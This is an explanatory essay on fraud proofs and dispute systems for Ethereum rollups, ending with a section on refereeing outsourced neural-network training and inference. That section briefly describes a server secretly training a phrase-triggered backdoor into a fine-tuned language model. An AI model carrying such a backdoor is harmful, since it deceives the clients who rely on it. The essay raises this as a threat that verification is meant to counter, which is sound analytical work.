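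Buterin favours a simpler switch for rollups at Stage 1, the middle level of L2BEAT's scale for how little a rollup relies on trusted people. He would reduce their window to one or two days and let any single member of the security council extend it to seven days or more. Stage 1 users already trust the council not to steal their funds, and Buterin considers a corrupt council about as extreme an event as a censoring majority. He would keep seven days for Stage 2, where the aim is to be as secure as Ethereum.

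Some respondents argue that this would make councils a permanent substitute for a working dispute process. One suggests a compromise in which users could withdraw only 1% of a rollup's money after one day and would wait seven days for the rest.

L2BEAT settled on five days for Stage 1 and kept seven for Stage 2. Its *Stage 1 update* allows one day for bribery and four for network failures. Four days is eight times as long as the 2016 split lasted. The update calculates that a tip of about $14 million would get a transaction included within a day against an attacker spending $100 billion, but this covers only one move. By Berger and colleagues' formula, 60 moves would cost about $840 million in one day, or $167 million if Carol could use all five days. L2BEAT's calculation is much more reassuring if one successful move extends the window, as its earlier analysis assumed.

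The new minimum also resolved a problem with Arbitrum One, which had accidentally fallen below L2BEAT's previous seven-day minimum. Arbitrum's *challenge period* guide recommends 45,818 Ethereum blocks and calls this approximately a week. That was correct when blocks took about 13 seconds, but they now take 12, so the period is shorter than seven days.

### Inclusion lists

Ethereum could also make weak censorship harder for everyone. The main proposal, *EIP-7805* by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, is known as FOCIL, short for fork-choice enforced inclusion lists. It would choose a committee of validators for every slot. Each member would publish a list of pending transactions that ought to go into a block, and other validators would vote only for a block that complies with the lists. The *focil-devnet-0 spec*, a plan for a test network, sets the committee's size at 16.

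Bribing a committee is expensive because Carol can promise her whole tip to whoever lists her move, split evenly if several members do. A member who expects all the others to refuse can earn the entire tip by listing it, so the thief has to offer each member about that much. Berger and colleagues prove that this multiplies the cost of censorship by almost the number of members. With 16 members, Carol would need roughly $750,000 instead of $12 million. L2BEAT thought FOCIL might make a window of a couple of days safe against weak censorship.

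That may be too optimistic. As someone pointed out in a reply to Buterin, the thief could ignore the committee and bribe the proposer to produce no block at all. FOCIL also doesn't stop strong censorship, since it relies on a majority of validators to enforce the lists.

Ethereum has no date for adopting FOCIL. The Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026) reports that developers first moved it out of the Glamsterdam upgrade to keep that upgrade small. They then made it the main feature of the next upgrade, *Hegotá*, but on 3 December 2026 they agreed to drop it from Hegotá as well, so they could concentrate on signatures that quantum computers can't break. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that FOCIL's champions led the withdrawal and that all six teams that write Ethereum's execution software supported it. The decision still needs formal approval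 on a call the following week.

### When the sequencer refuses a transaction

A rollup's sequencer can't censor a dispute, because the players send their moves directly to Ethereum. But the sequencer can refuse Alice's withdrawal, which begins as a transaction on the rollup. Without a way around the sequencer, she could never get her 2 ether out, even if the proposers and challengers were all honest.

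Forced inclusion lets Alice send her transaction to a contract on Ethereum, which the rollup's state transition function reads along with the sequencer's data. Once OP Mainnet's 12-hour limit has passed, any state root that omits her transaction is false, and Carol can defeat it like any other false root. Alice's protection therefore depends on the dispute system, and she still has to wait out the withdrawal period afterwards.

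Weak censorship is unlikely to stop someone who needs to get only one transaction onto Ethereum. The delay matters more to a trader who has to sell within ten minutes to avoid a loss, because a sale forced through twelve hours later may get a much worse price.

### What the wait costs

Buterin says almost all users avoid the week-long wait by going through liquidity providers, who pay them on Ethereum immediately, take over their money on the rollup and wait for the withdrawal themselves. A provider can run its own node to check that the withdrawal is valid, so its fee is mainly for the use of its money. *Plasma Cash* (2019) describes a similar arrangement for Plasma, in which a user turns a pending exit into a token and sells it at a discount to someone willing to wait.

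At 5% annual interest, waiting a week costs about 0.1%, or 0.002 ether on Alice's 2 ether. Competition often keeps fees at or below this level. One provider who replied to Buterin said the total revenue from a transfer is 0.005% to 0.1%, usually towards the lower end.

Fees can rise sharply when many people want to leave the same rollup. Hart, who works on a bridge called Across, gives the example of $10 million leaving a rollup with nothing coming back. A provider that advances the money can't use it for anything else for a week, and may charge 2% or more, about twenty times the interest. Alice would then pay 0.04 ether. Hart guesses that a one-day window would cap such fees at around 0.25%, and a one-hour window at 0.02%.

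The wait also limits how much providers can pay out. A provider that advances $1 million a day needs $7 million if every withdrawal takes a week, but only $1 million if it takes a day. The other provider expects a one-day window to reduce fees by just 20% to 30%, because providers work on a timescale of hours and can already move money through a centralised exchange in about 20 minutes. That route is cheap, but it requires trusting the exchange, and the rollup's dispute system was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

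## What happened on live networks from 2021 to 2026

Optimism launched in 2021 with fraud proofs, found problems with them and quickly withdrew them. Karl Floersch, head of OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, told CoinDesk (2024) that his team "literally deleted the entire system" and wrote a new one. Until June 2024, nobody could dispute a false state root on Optimism, and users had to trust its security council to return their money.

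At one point, nearly $9 billion held on Arbitrum and Optimism depended on that trust, $5.82 billion of it on Arbitrum, according to Blockworks' *Staying optimistic about Ethereum’s optimistic rollups*. Arbitrum had a working dispute system, but only organisations on a closed list could use it.

On 10 June 2024 Optimism opened disputes on OP Mainnet to everyone. The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* reported that Base, Metal, Mode and Zora would be next, and that the council could bring back appointed proposers if the system failed. The Optimism Foundation brought them back two months later, after reviewers found several flaws (The Block, *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits*, 2024).

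### The flaws of August 2024

Three reviews, by Spearbit, Cantina and Code4rena, found the flaws. In *Upgrade Proposal #10*, Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, lists the twelve that Optimism decided to fix at once. The proposal rates two as high severity, three as medium and seven as low, and says nobody had exploited any of them.

One of the two serious flaws would have let an attacker defeat a correct root. If Alice had posted the correct root for block 13, an attacker could have answered with a run that continued to block 14, because the contract passed the wrong block number to the fault proof program. He wouldn't have had to play to the deepest level, so he wouldn't have needed the largest bonds.

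The other was in Cannon's handling of memory. A program could request so much memory that the address wrapped round to zero, giving it access to its own instructions. In theory, an attacker could then have made the machine run arbitrary code. The reviewers didn't supply a working attack, and OP Labs thought that protections in the Go language made one infeasible.

The medium-severity flaws all involved the pre-image oracle. One was the gas problem that Spearbit found. Another let an attacker insert false data by skipping the period for objecting to a large pre-image. That period was also longer than the extra time on a player's clock, so an honest challenger could run out of time before the final move and lose her bonds, although the game would still reach the right result.

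OP Labs had released the dispute contracts without an audit because it expected the fallback to appointed proposers, which it had audited, to catch any errors. It didn't commission an outside review of the fixes either, and one commenter on the proposal objected. Another argued that if bugs are common and the system often runs in fallback mode, users mostly depend on the people in charge being honest, which permissionless disputes were supposed to avoid.

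The suspension also invalidated every pending withdrawal. Someone who had waited six days had to start again and wait 13 days in total. Optimism planned to reopen disputes with an upgrade called Granite. The upgrade took effect on 11 September 2024, according to Base's *Granite*.

Optimism later found another bug, in how its software loaded blob data for the last stage of a dispute. Optimism's *Vulnerability disclosure* says the bug could have made a game end with the wrong result. This time Optimism left disputes open, because an attacker would have needed about 300 ether in bonds and the council could have cancelled the result. Mofi had proposed this policy in 2024: suspend disputes before disclosing a flaw that is cheap to exploit, but disclose an expensive one immediately and cancel any game that exploits it. Mofi expected the attacker to lose his bonds when a game was cancelled, but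 the contract now returns them, so an attacker would risk much less.

### How many chains have working disputes

Buterin proposed grading rollups in stages in 2022, and L2BEAT introduced its version in 2023. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) sets these main requirements for an optimistic rollup:

| Stage | Who is in control | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few operators | A proper proof system, with data and state roots on Ethereum, and at least five outsiders who can submit fraud proofs |
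| 1 | Code that a security council can override | Bugs aside, blocking withdrawals indefinitely or forcing through a false one would take at least 75% of the council; anyone else's upgrades leave users seven days to exit |
| 2 | Code | Anyone can submit a fraud proof, users have 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade, and the council can act only on errors that the chain itself reveals |

A rollup at a higher stage isn't necessarily safer. L2BEAT warns that a team could easily release a very unsafe Stage 2 rollup by giving up control of code that contains serious bugs.

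In late October 2026, L2BEAT listed 20 chains in Optimism's family and 19 in Arbitrum's. Only four of the 39 were at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain. Those four held about $12.3 billion of the $15.8 billion on all 39 chains. Celo and Arbitrum Nova were at Stage 0, and the other 33 had no stage. One of those 33, Robinhood Chain, held $2.26 billion and used BoLD, but it gave users no way to get a transaction included if the sequencer refused it.

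Thirteen of the 20 chains in Optimism's family had no working proof system. They included Metal, Mode and Zora, which had been due to get one in 2024, after OP Mainnet. Most of users' money is on the minority of chains where outsiders can dispute a false root.

No chain in either family has reached Stage 2. Facet, a small rollup outside both families, announced that it was the first general-purpose rollup to do so. It held $638,000 in May 2026, according to L2BEAT.

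### Whether a fraud proof has ever stopped a thief

There is no confirmed case of a fraud proof defeating a thief's false state root on a live network. The possible exception is Kroma, a chain based on Optimism's software that used validity proofs to settle disputes. Kroma said anyone could validate and challenge claims, and there were reports of a successful challenge there in 2024. The reports are unconfirmed, and even a genuine challenge could have defeated a test claim or a faulty server's output rather than a thief's claim. L2BEAT now says Kroma's proof system isn't fully functional.

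Other events are easier to classify. L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2* describes a tournament that finished on Ethereum for an experimental Cartesi rollup as only an example. The incidents on BOB and Phala, described below, were software faults.

Nobody is known to have stolen money with a false root, which is encouraging given how much was at stake, but the record is short. OP Mainnet has had open disputes since June 2024, apart from the suspension, and Arbitrum One since February 2025, for a total of about 4.2 years across the two chains. Even if such thefts succeeded once every 17 months on average on each chain, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

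The code also keeps changing. L2BEAT counts seven critical changes a year to OP Mainnet's contracts, or about one every seven weeks. It also compares the age of a project's code with how old other projects' code was when attackers exploited it. About six weeks after its September 2026 upgrade, OP Mainnet's code was older than the exploited code had been in 52% of recorded cases.

The absence of attacks also doesn't show what prevented them. Potential thieves may have expected to lose a dispute, expected the council to cancel a false result, or failed to find a usable flaw. If the council deterred them, the absence of attacks is little evidence that the dispute system could protect users alone.

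### When the referee runs the wrong program

An honest server loses if the referee's program follows different rules from the rollup's.

BOB, a rollup for Bitcoin users that holds about $75 million, has had two problems of this kind. In December 2025 it dealt with a bug in Kona's derivation code, which reconstructs the rollup's blocks from the data on Ethereum. L2BEAT's *BOB* records that the fix was to update the proof system and manually resolve one state root, which the proof system was meant to settle itself.

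In September 2026 BOB switched to a version of Optimism's dispute game that only approved parties can play. The game's contract uses a release of op-program that is older than Jovian, an upgrade to the rollup's rules that BOB had already adopted. That release can't reconstruct BOB's current blocks, so L2BEAT concludes that running it can't resolve any dispute correctly. The contracts can still bisect a dispute down to one instruction and check it, but BOB's users rely entirely on the approved proposer and challengers. The proposer posts no bond, and each side now has 12 hours on its clock, down from 3.5 days.

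Phala, a much smaller chain with about $600,000, uses the same release of op-program. L2BEAT's *Phala* reports that the program crashes in any dispute because Phala's chain ID isn't on its list of supported chains. Optimism has warned operators about this kind of omission. Since a crash counts against the disputed claim, an approved challenger could defeat even a correct root.

L2BEAT lists three more chains that use this release: Aevo, Orderly Network and Nillion. Sharing a program saves each chain the trouble of building and checking its own, but a serious error in it could affect all five at once.

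Kona has the same problem on a larger scale. On 28 April 2026 Celo, whose proof system depends on Kona's code, fixed two flaws in it. One was an error in decompressing the published transaction data, which a malicious sequencer could have exploited to make proofs of correct results fail. The other was that the program didn't start from the root both sides had accepted, so a malicious proposer could have generated proofs from the wrong starting point.

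Two weeks later, Optimism released a critical security fix for how Kona handled destroyed accounts' data. OP Mainnet now depends on Kona for all new disputes.

Celo uses validity proofs, as BOB did until September 2026, while OP Mainnet uses bisection. Using different proof methods does not protect these chains from an error in Kona, because each method would prove Kona's incorrect result.

Shared code can also stop a dispute from starting, since servers with the same bug agree with one another. All the test networks built on Optimism's software once used outdated settings to calculate a fee for blobs. Optimism's *Blob fee bug* says they were all producing a "wrong" chain (quotation marks in the original). Developers found the bug before it could affect the main networks.

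### Do independently written programs fail independently?

One remedy is to have different people write several versions of the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this approach in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After the programs had passed an initial test, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs.

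Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as one would expect if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some inputs were simply harder to handle correctly, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. (Language models may also share errors, even when different companies train them.)

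The experiment's results are fairly encouraging for using several programs, although it is often cited as evidence against doing so. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that two programs picked at random failed together on only about 13. If failures were independent, the expected number would have been less than one, so the second program helped much less than independence would predict. Even so, joint failures were about 50 times rarer than failures of a single program. Two programs that fail together may also give different wrong answers, which would reveal the failure.

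Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of the approach, and others criticised the experiment, arguing that the students lacked experience, the initial testing was too weak, and the development process didn't do enough to prevent shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not claimed that using several programs was useless.

The critics may be right that professionals would share fewer errors than the students did, so the factor of ten shouldn't be applied directly to rollups. But rollup developers often reuse each other's code, which the students didn't do. Two teams' programs aren't independent if both import the same library, even if each team writes the rest itself.

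### A second program or a security council

A rollup with two programs also needs a rule for when their results differ. If the contract accepts a root only when both programs approve it, one faulty program can't get a false root accepted, but it can block a correct one. If approval from either program is enough, one faulty program can get a false root accepted and allow a theft. The stricter rule is usually better, since a blocked withdrawal is easier to fix than a theft.

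Somebody still has to resolve a disagreement, or withdrawals could remain blocked forever. At Stage 2, L2BEAT allows a council to do this if the error is detectable on-chain. Its example is Polygon zkEVM, a validity-proof rollup that enters an emergency mode if someone submits two valid proofs with contradictory results. This rule gives the council very little power, but it also prevents the council from stepping in when both programs make the same mistake.

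A second program also takes a lot of work, because developers have to write it, test it and update it whenever the rollup's rules change. Optimism dropped op-program in 2026, while Base has moved to two proof systems.

A council with wider powers can deal with errors that nobody anticipated, as long as it notices them in time. But it could also steal from the users it is supposed to protect. Even without a council, whoever controls a chain's contracts can move users' money. On 13 October 2026 the administrator of HashKey Chain, a chain in Optimism's family, replaced a contract for six minutes and moved $142,818 in a digital currency out of a user's account, according to L2BEAT. Fraud proofs can't prevent this, because the administrator can change the rules they enforce.

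Requiring many signatures makes such abuse harder. Suppose each of the thirteen members of OP Mainnet's council has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least ten are corrupt, enough to act, is about one in 47 million. But if each member instead has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that four or more are missing and the council can't act is about one in 29. The Optimism Foundation can pause withdrawals without waiting for ten members, which makes a missing council much less dangerous. The Foundation must also sign any upgrade to the contracts.

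The independence of council members is as doubtful as that of programs. Elected members of OP Mainnet's council have included OP Labs and organisations linked to Ink, Unichain and World Chain, three chains that use Optimism's software. Members might all accept the same mistaken explanation of a crisis, or come under pressure from the same government. L2BEAT, which grades the rollup, has also had a seat.

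A council can also hide weaknesses in the dispute system. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed that a Stage 1 rollup should keep its users safe without the council's help as long as there are no bugs. L2BEAT now says that OP Mainnet passes this test, although users might well need the council in an exhaustion attack.

In 2025 Cartesi released a small Stage 2 rollup on Ethereum as a bounty for anyone who could break its dispute system. The rollup had no council, and nobody had the power to change its contracts. On 24 September Cartesi's team found a bug that froze the rollup permanently, as L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot* records. Cartesi's *Honeypot is Dead, Long Live Honeypot* (2025) points out that the bug didn't let anyone steal the money, which belonged to Cartesi. On an ordinary rollup with the same bug, users' money could have been stuck for good. Cartesi released a corrected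 version in November.

In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) argues that moving to Stage 2 too early is a mistake, especially if it takes effort away from making the proof system more reliable. He wants sites such as L2BEAT to show how mature and well audited a proof system is alongside the rollup's stage. As in his proposal for shorter windows, he would let any one council member delay withdrawals, this time by a week or two. One honest member could then delay a theft long enough for the others to respond, though a hostile member could also hold up legitimate withdrawals. That risk seems worth taking while serious bugs still turn up in the referee's program every few months.

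## Base's move from interactive disputes to secure hardware and validity proofs

Base adopted Optimism's dispute game in October 2024, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*, and replaced it in May 2026 with an upgrade called Azul. Base gives two reasons for the change. Withdrawals took at least seven days because every state root had to wait out the full challenge window. Challengers also had to dispute every false root, so a thief could get one accepted if challengers couldn't fund all the disputes, as in the exhaustion attacks on Optimism's game. Trusted people could have intervened, but Base doesn't consider that a long-term solution for a rollup working toward Stage 2.

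Under Azul, every posted root must come with evidence that it is correct, usually a signature from secure hardware. Anyone can overrule that signature with a validity proof.

### How an enclave signs a root

An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read the program's memory or change what it does. Base uses Amazon's version, Nitro Enclaves. Each enclave holds a signing key that never leaves it.

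Before a contract can rely on that key, the key must be shown to belong to a real enclave running the right program. Amazon's system provides a signed statement, or attestation, that contains the public half of the key and a hash of the program. Under Base's specification, a registry contract on Ethereum checks Amazon's signature and rejects any statement that is an hour old or more, or that comes from an enclave in debug mode. Otherwise, it stores the key and the program's hash. Base's contracts then accept roots signed with that key, as long as the stored hash matches that of the program they expect.

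The signature can be trusted only if the hardware keeps the key secret, because anyone who extracted the key could sign any root. Base's users also have to trust Amazon not to vouch for a fake enclave. Taiko, another rollup that uses enclaves, lets their registrations expire to guard against attacks that leak secrets from the hardware, according to OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Re-Audit*. On Base, a registered key stays valid after Amazon's certificate for it expires, until someone removes the key.

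### From claim to verdict

A root normally goes through the following steps. The numbers come from L2BEAT's *Base Chain*.

1. An approved proposer asks an enclave to execute the next 600 blocks. The enclave signs the result, which includes the state root after every 30 blocks.
2. The proposer checks the final root against its own node and posts all 20 roots on Ethereum, with the signature and a bond of 0.05 ether.
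3. If nobody objects within five days, the contract accepts the final root.
4. Anyone can add a validity proof for the same root, which cuts the wait to one day.
5. If the root is false, anyone can submit a validity proof that one of the 20 stretches ends in a different state. Unless somebody refutes this challenge within seven days, the contract rejects the root and gives the bond to the challenger.

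People without approval can also propose roots, but they have to supply a validity proof at the start.

Suppose a thief has stolen an enclave's key and controls an approved proposer. He posts correct roots for the first 180 blocks and false ones after that. Carol executes the blocks herself and finds that his seventh root is the first to differ from hers. She proves that blocks 181 to 210, starting from his sixth root, lead to her seventh. The contract checks her proof in one transaction.

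As in bisection, the referee only has to check one disputed stretch. But the proposer has to publish 20 roots in advance, so no search is needed to find that stretch, and the validity proof lets the contract check 30 whole blocks instead of one instruction.

Carol is also much harder to censor because she needs to make only one move. Five days contain 36,000 Ethereum blocks, so by Berger and colleagues' auction formula, she could outbid a thief who has $10 billion with about $280,000 for tips. In a week-long dispute of 60 moves, she would need $12 million.

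### When a proof system contradicts itself

Carol can't challenge a false root in this way if it already has a validity proof. Such a proof shouldn't exist, but an error in the proof system might let somebody produce one. She can instead respond with a validity proof of the correct result. The computation is deterministic, so two proofs that start from the same state and end in different states show that the proof system is broken.

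The contract can't determine which proof is right, so it removes the proof from the disputed root and disables that proof system for all roots until Base upgrades or reconfigures its contracts. If the false root has no other proof, the contract can never accept it. The same rule applies if two enclaves sign contradictory results. Only approved parties can submit an enclave's signature, and Base runs a challenger that can do so.

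The five-day wait therefore has a different purpose than the wait on OP Mainnet, where challengers need time to play a dispute. Base (2026), announcing a later upgrade called Beryl, says the delay is now for detecting and disabling a faulty prover. Beryl cut the wait for roots with one proof from seven days to five, so a liquidity provider that advances $1 million a day needs $5 million instead of $7 million.

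An attacker who knows of an error in the validity-proof system could also deliberately disable it by submitting a false proof and a second proof that contradicts it. Outsiders could not then challenge the enclaves until Base repaired the system. If the attacker had also compromised an enclave, they could post a false root during that time, and users would depend on Base's challenger or its guardian to stop them.

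Taiko can require both an enclave's signature and a validity proof, whereas Base requires both only for the one-day wait. If one of the two systems is faulty, a thief can still succeed on Base if nobody contradicts him for five days. The advantage of Base's approach is that withdrawals can continue if one system stops working.

Neither rule helps if both systems make the same mistake. This could happen if they share much of the Reth- and Kona-based code that all of Base's nodes have run since Azul.

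### Why Base is still an optimistic rollup

L2BEAT classes Base as a Stage 1 optimistic rollup. The term "optimistic" fits because a root with only an enclave's signature takes effect unless somebody contradicts it in time. Validity proofs mostly serve as fraud proofs. Base says people rarely use the one-day path because the proofs cost too much, but it may later add validity proofs to every root. Succinct makes SP1, the software that produces these proofs, and its *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1* describes Azul as a step towards full validity proving.

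Coinbase controls the list of enclaves. Changing it takes three signatures from a group of six and doesn't require the security council. The holder of a separate key can also add and remove enclaves. But adding one requires a valid attestation from Amazon, and changing the program that the contracts expect requires the council's approval as well. Coinbase can therefore exclude enclaves more easily than it can forge a result. If it removed them all, others could still propose roots with validity proofs.

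Outsiders might not be ready to post roots themselves. L2BEAT recorded a gap of more than 23 hours on 8 and 9 October 2026 in which nobody posted a root, although an outsider with a validity proof could have done so. The usual interval is 48 minutes.

Coinbase and the council can also replace the contracts together, without a delay for users to leave first. The council needs eight of its eleven members to agree. Five of the six organisations on it are projects in Base's ecosystem, so it may be less independent than its size suggests.

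### What validity proofs cost

Succinct says SP1 can prove 99.7% of Ethereum's blocks in under 12 seconds, the time between blocks, on 16 RTX 5090 graphics cards. That equipment is expensive for a volunteer, but it is smaller than the supercomputer that critics of validity proofs still had in mind in 2025.

According to prices Coutinho and Teixeira collected in September 2025, proving an average Ethereum block cost about $0.02 with SP1, $0.03 with Pico, $0.075 with ZisK and $0.21 with R0VM. At $0.02 a block, proving every Ethereum block for a year would cost about $53,000. Of the four systems, only ZisK met the usual security target of 128 bits, which means that an attacker would need about 2^128 operations to break it. Neither ZisK nor SP1 was secure against quantum computers.

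Rollups cost more to prove. Proving an OP Mainnet block with SP1 cost about $0.21, and such rollups produce a block every two seconds. Coutinho and Teixeira assume $0.33 per block, which comes to about $100,000 a week, or $5.2 million a year, for one rollup of modest size. Arbitrum estimated that proving Arbitrum One would cost about $14 million a year. Prices have probably fallen since, but a rollup pays for proofs even if nobody cheats. With enclaves, the cost is closer to that of running a node.

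On Base, a challenger has to prove only 30 blocks, which costs about $10 at $0.33 each. The $0.33 estimate is based on much smaller blocks than Base's, so a total of $100 may be more realistic. The reward of 0.05 ether is worth $150 if ether costs $3,000. This leaves a small profit on a successful challenge, but hardly enough to pay an outsider to keep watching for something to challenge.

A challenger on OP Mainnet may have to lock up a bond of 361 ether, while a challenger on Base doesn't post one. Fees for disputes on OP Mainnet aren't much higher than on Base. *SI-RVP*, a 2026 proposal for a mixed design, estimates that a full dispute on OP Mainnet uses 10 to 15 million gas, or $60 to $90 at 2 gwei per unit of gas.

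The table compares these designs with a rollup that requires a validity proof for every root.

| | Interactive disputes on OP Mainnet | Base's system | Validity proofs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must assume | Secure hashes, a correct referee, and an honest side with enough money | Sound enclaves, or a challenger who can produce a validity proof | A sound proof system and a correct verifier |
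| Who must be awake | A challenger, whenever anyone posts a false root | A challenger, if an enclave or the proof system has failed | A prover, to keep withdrawals moving |
| Cost when nobody cheats | About the cost of running nodes | About the cost of running nodes, some of them in enclaves | Perhaps $100,000 a week for a modest rollup |
| Cost of a dispute | $60 to $90 in fees, with up to 361 ether locked up | Perhaps $10 to $100 for a proof, plus a few dollars in fees | No disputes |
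| Time to finality | 7 days without a dispute | 5 days with one proof, 1 day with two | Minutes to hours |
| What a bug can do | Make the wrong side win a dispute | Get a false root accepted if nobody contradicts it in time, or switch off a proof system | Get a false root accepted at once |

This looks like a good trade for Base. Anyone with 0.08 ether can post a false root on OP Mainnet and force honest people to respond, whereas a thief on Base first has to compromise an enclave or find an error in SP1. But Base's users have to trust Amazon's hardware and a much more complicated verifier.

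Validity proofs alone also prevent an attacker from getting a false root accepted by censoring everyone else, though he can still stop withdrawals by blocking a prover's transactions. Base doesn't have this protection for a root that relies on an enclave, which is another reason to keep the wait longer than a day.

### One proof instead of many moves

Some rollups have combined the two methods without enclaves. Kailua and OP Succinct Lite both let people post roots without a proof and settle any disagreement with a single validity proof. Boundless' *Design Overview* explains that a Kailua proposer publishes intermediate roots as well as the final one, and that two contradictory proposals automatically count as a dispute.

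BOB was the first rollup to use such proofs on a live network, according to Conduit, which helped develop Kailua. Each proposal on BOB covered 12 hours, or 21,600 blocks, divided into 3,600 stretches of six blocks, and came with a bond of 0.5 ether. BOB has since returned to approved operators. Succinct listed Facet, the small rollup that later announced it had reached Stage 2, among the launch partners for OP Succinct Lite.

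Coutinho and Teixeira reviewed these designs in 2025 and also posted their review on ethresear.ch, an Ethereum research forum. They work on Dave, but they acknowledge that the main strength of the competing approach is that one honest party can stop any false root with only one proof.

Their strongest objection is about liveness. An attacker can post 3,600 false claims, each with an error in a different stretch, and honest provers then have to prove every stretch. If they have only a hundredth of the computing power needed, the rollup confirms results at a hundredth of its normal speed. To keep up, they would need about $100,000 for each week of blocks before receiving any rewards. At 3.5 minutes per block, a single machine working through that week would take about two years. (Coutinho and Teixeira write one year, but their own numbers give two.)

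This gets worse as rollups grow. With 400 times as many transactions, a week's proofs would cost $40 million at the same prices, while a bisection would need only nine more comparisons.

Boundless argues in Kailua's documentation that the system forces attackers with many identities to prove each other's faults, at no added cost to the honest side. That would help if the attackers were rivals, but one person using all the identities to delay withdrawals would have no reason to prove anything.

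Honest provers may also waste money competing. If ten of them prove the same error, only the first gets paid. Coutinho and Teixeira calculate that the waste keeps growing with the number of provers even if each decides at random whether to take part. Their equation seems wrong, because it multiplies a prover's cost by the chance of taking part, but not the reward. If it multiplied both, the total would depend only on the reward. With a reward of ten times the cost of a proof, provers would produce about ten proofs on average, whether 20 or 2,000 were competing.

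A more serious problem is that an attacker can prepare a proof against his own false claim, submit it just before the honest prover does, and get his bond back. The honest prover has paid for a proof but earns nothing. Coutinho and Teixeira recommend paying only for a proof of the earliest error and destroying half of every lost bond.

The second measure works quite well with BOB's numbers. At $3,000 per ether, the attacker would lose $750 for each false claim, about 150 times what an honest prover would spend (about $2 on proving six blocks and $3 on fees). On Arbitrum, that ratio is only 6.5. But with 400 times as many transactions, the proof would cost about $800 and the attacker would no longer have to outspend the honest side, so the bond would have to rise with the rollup's capacity.

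Azul largely avoids the flooding problem because an attacker needs a proof for every false root. Its challengers would face flooding only if somebody had compromised both an enclave and an approved proposer.

*SI-RVP* instead has the two sides bisect the dispute off Ethereum and then submit a validity proof for a single instruction, which takes much less computation than proving whole blocks. It estimates that this would use about a tenth as much gas as a full dispute on OP Mainnet and take roughly 47 minutes, though the time is modeled rather than measured. The design keeps the seven-day window.

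### The case for keeping interactive disputes

Interactive disputes require very little computation while everyone is honest, and they rest on simpler cryptography than validity proofs. Bisection needs only a secure hash function and a contract that can execute one instruction. A validity-proof system has to translate an entire computation into mathematical constraints, and one missing constraint can let a dishonest prover prove something false.

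Such errors still turn up. The rollup Scroll reported a flaw that could have let an attacker finalise an arbitrary root (EconoTimes, *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs*, 2026). Succinct reported another, which didn't affect the types of proof that Ethereum contracts normally check (EconoTimes, *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs*, 2026). AI may help to find more. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their AI auditor found a critical error in a library for the proof system OpenVM. The error would have let a dishonest prover fake the result of any pairing check.

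Interactive systems have also had serious bugs, including those that led Optimism to suspend its disputes in 2024. Simplicity therefore isn't a decisive argument, though it makes the code easier to check. The time people have to react matters more. In a rollup that relies on validity proofs alone, a false proof can take effect before anyone notices it, whereas Base and the interactive systems both leave several days to respond.

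*Native proof verification*, a 2026 proposal, would have Ethereum itself check validity proofs, so rollups would no longer need their own verifier contracts. Ethereum's developers would maintain the verification code, but an error in it could affect many rollups at once.

The best interactive designs are also much better than the one Base abandoned. Coutinho and Teixeira say that taking part in Dave requires a laptop and a bond of 1 ether, which the honest side always gets back. Dave uses a validity proof for its last step, so rollups can combine interactive disputes with validity proofs.

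Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet and Robinhood Chain still use bisection to settle disputes about withdrawals. Scroll and Celo use validity proofs. Mantle, X Layer and Morph use the same SP1 verifier software as Base, according to L2BEAT. Succinct says the largest rollups all plan to use validity proofs, and names Optimism and Arbitrum among those adopting SP1, but neither has yet replaced its main dispute system. In April 2026, just before Azul, The Defiant's *Base Announces Azul Upgrade* ranked Arbitrum One first among rollups with just over $16 billion and Base second with $12.12 billion.

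## Refereeing neural-network training and inference

A client without suitable hardware might pay strangers to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. A dishonest server could stop early or leave out some of the data and still return a file of several billion numbers that looks much like the right one. A malicious server could also train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Inference, which means running a finished model, carries a similar risk, because a server can save money on every answer by substituting a cheaper model.

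A validity proof would settle the matter, but proofs take even more computation for neural networks than for blockchains. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, timed several proof systems on graphics cards. Proving one step of a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on a model with 7 billion parameters, took between 38 seconds and about four minutes, or 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. For inference, proving one layer of a model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

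Graphics cards are good at low-precision arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often very large ones. A proof must also account for every intermediate value. For a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory, and the prover has to work through the values one layer at a time.

The computation needed to prove inference may be falling sharply. The company Attestable reports proving the output of Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, at 53 tokens (word fragments) per second on one H100 graphics card. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that by August 2026 Attestable hadn't said which proof system it uses, which a client would need to know before relying on the proofs.

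Refereed delegation needs no such proofs, but bisection works only if honest servers get identical results, and with neural networks they usually don't.

### Why honest servers disagree

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2^24), but just above that it can store only even ones.

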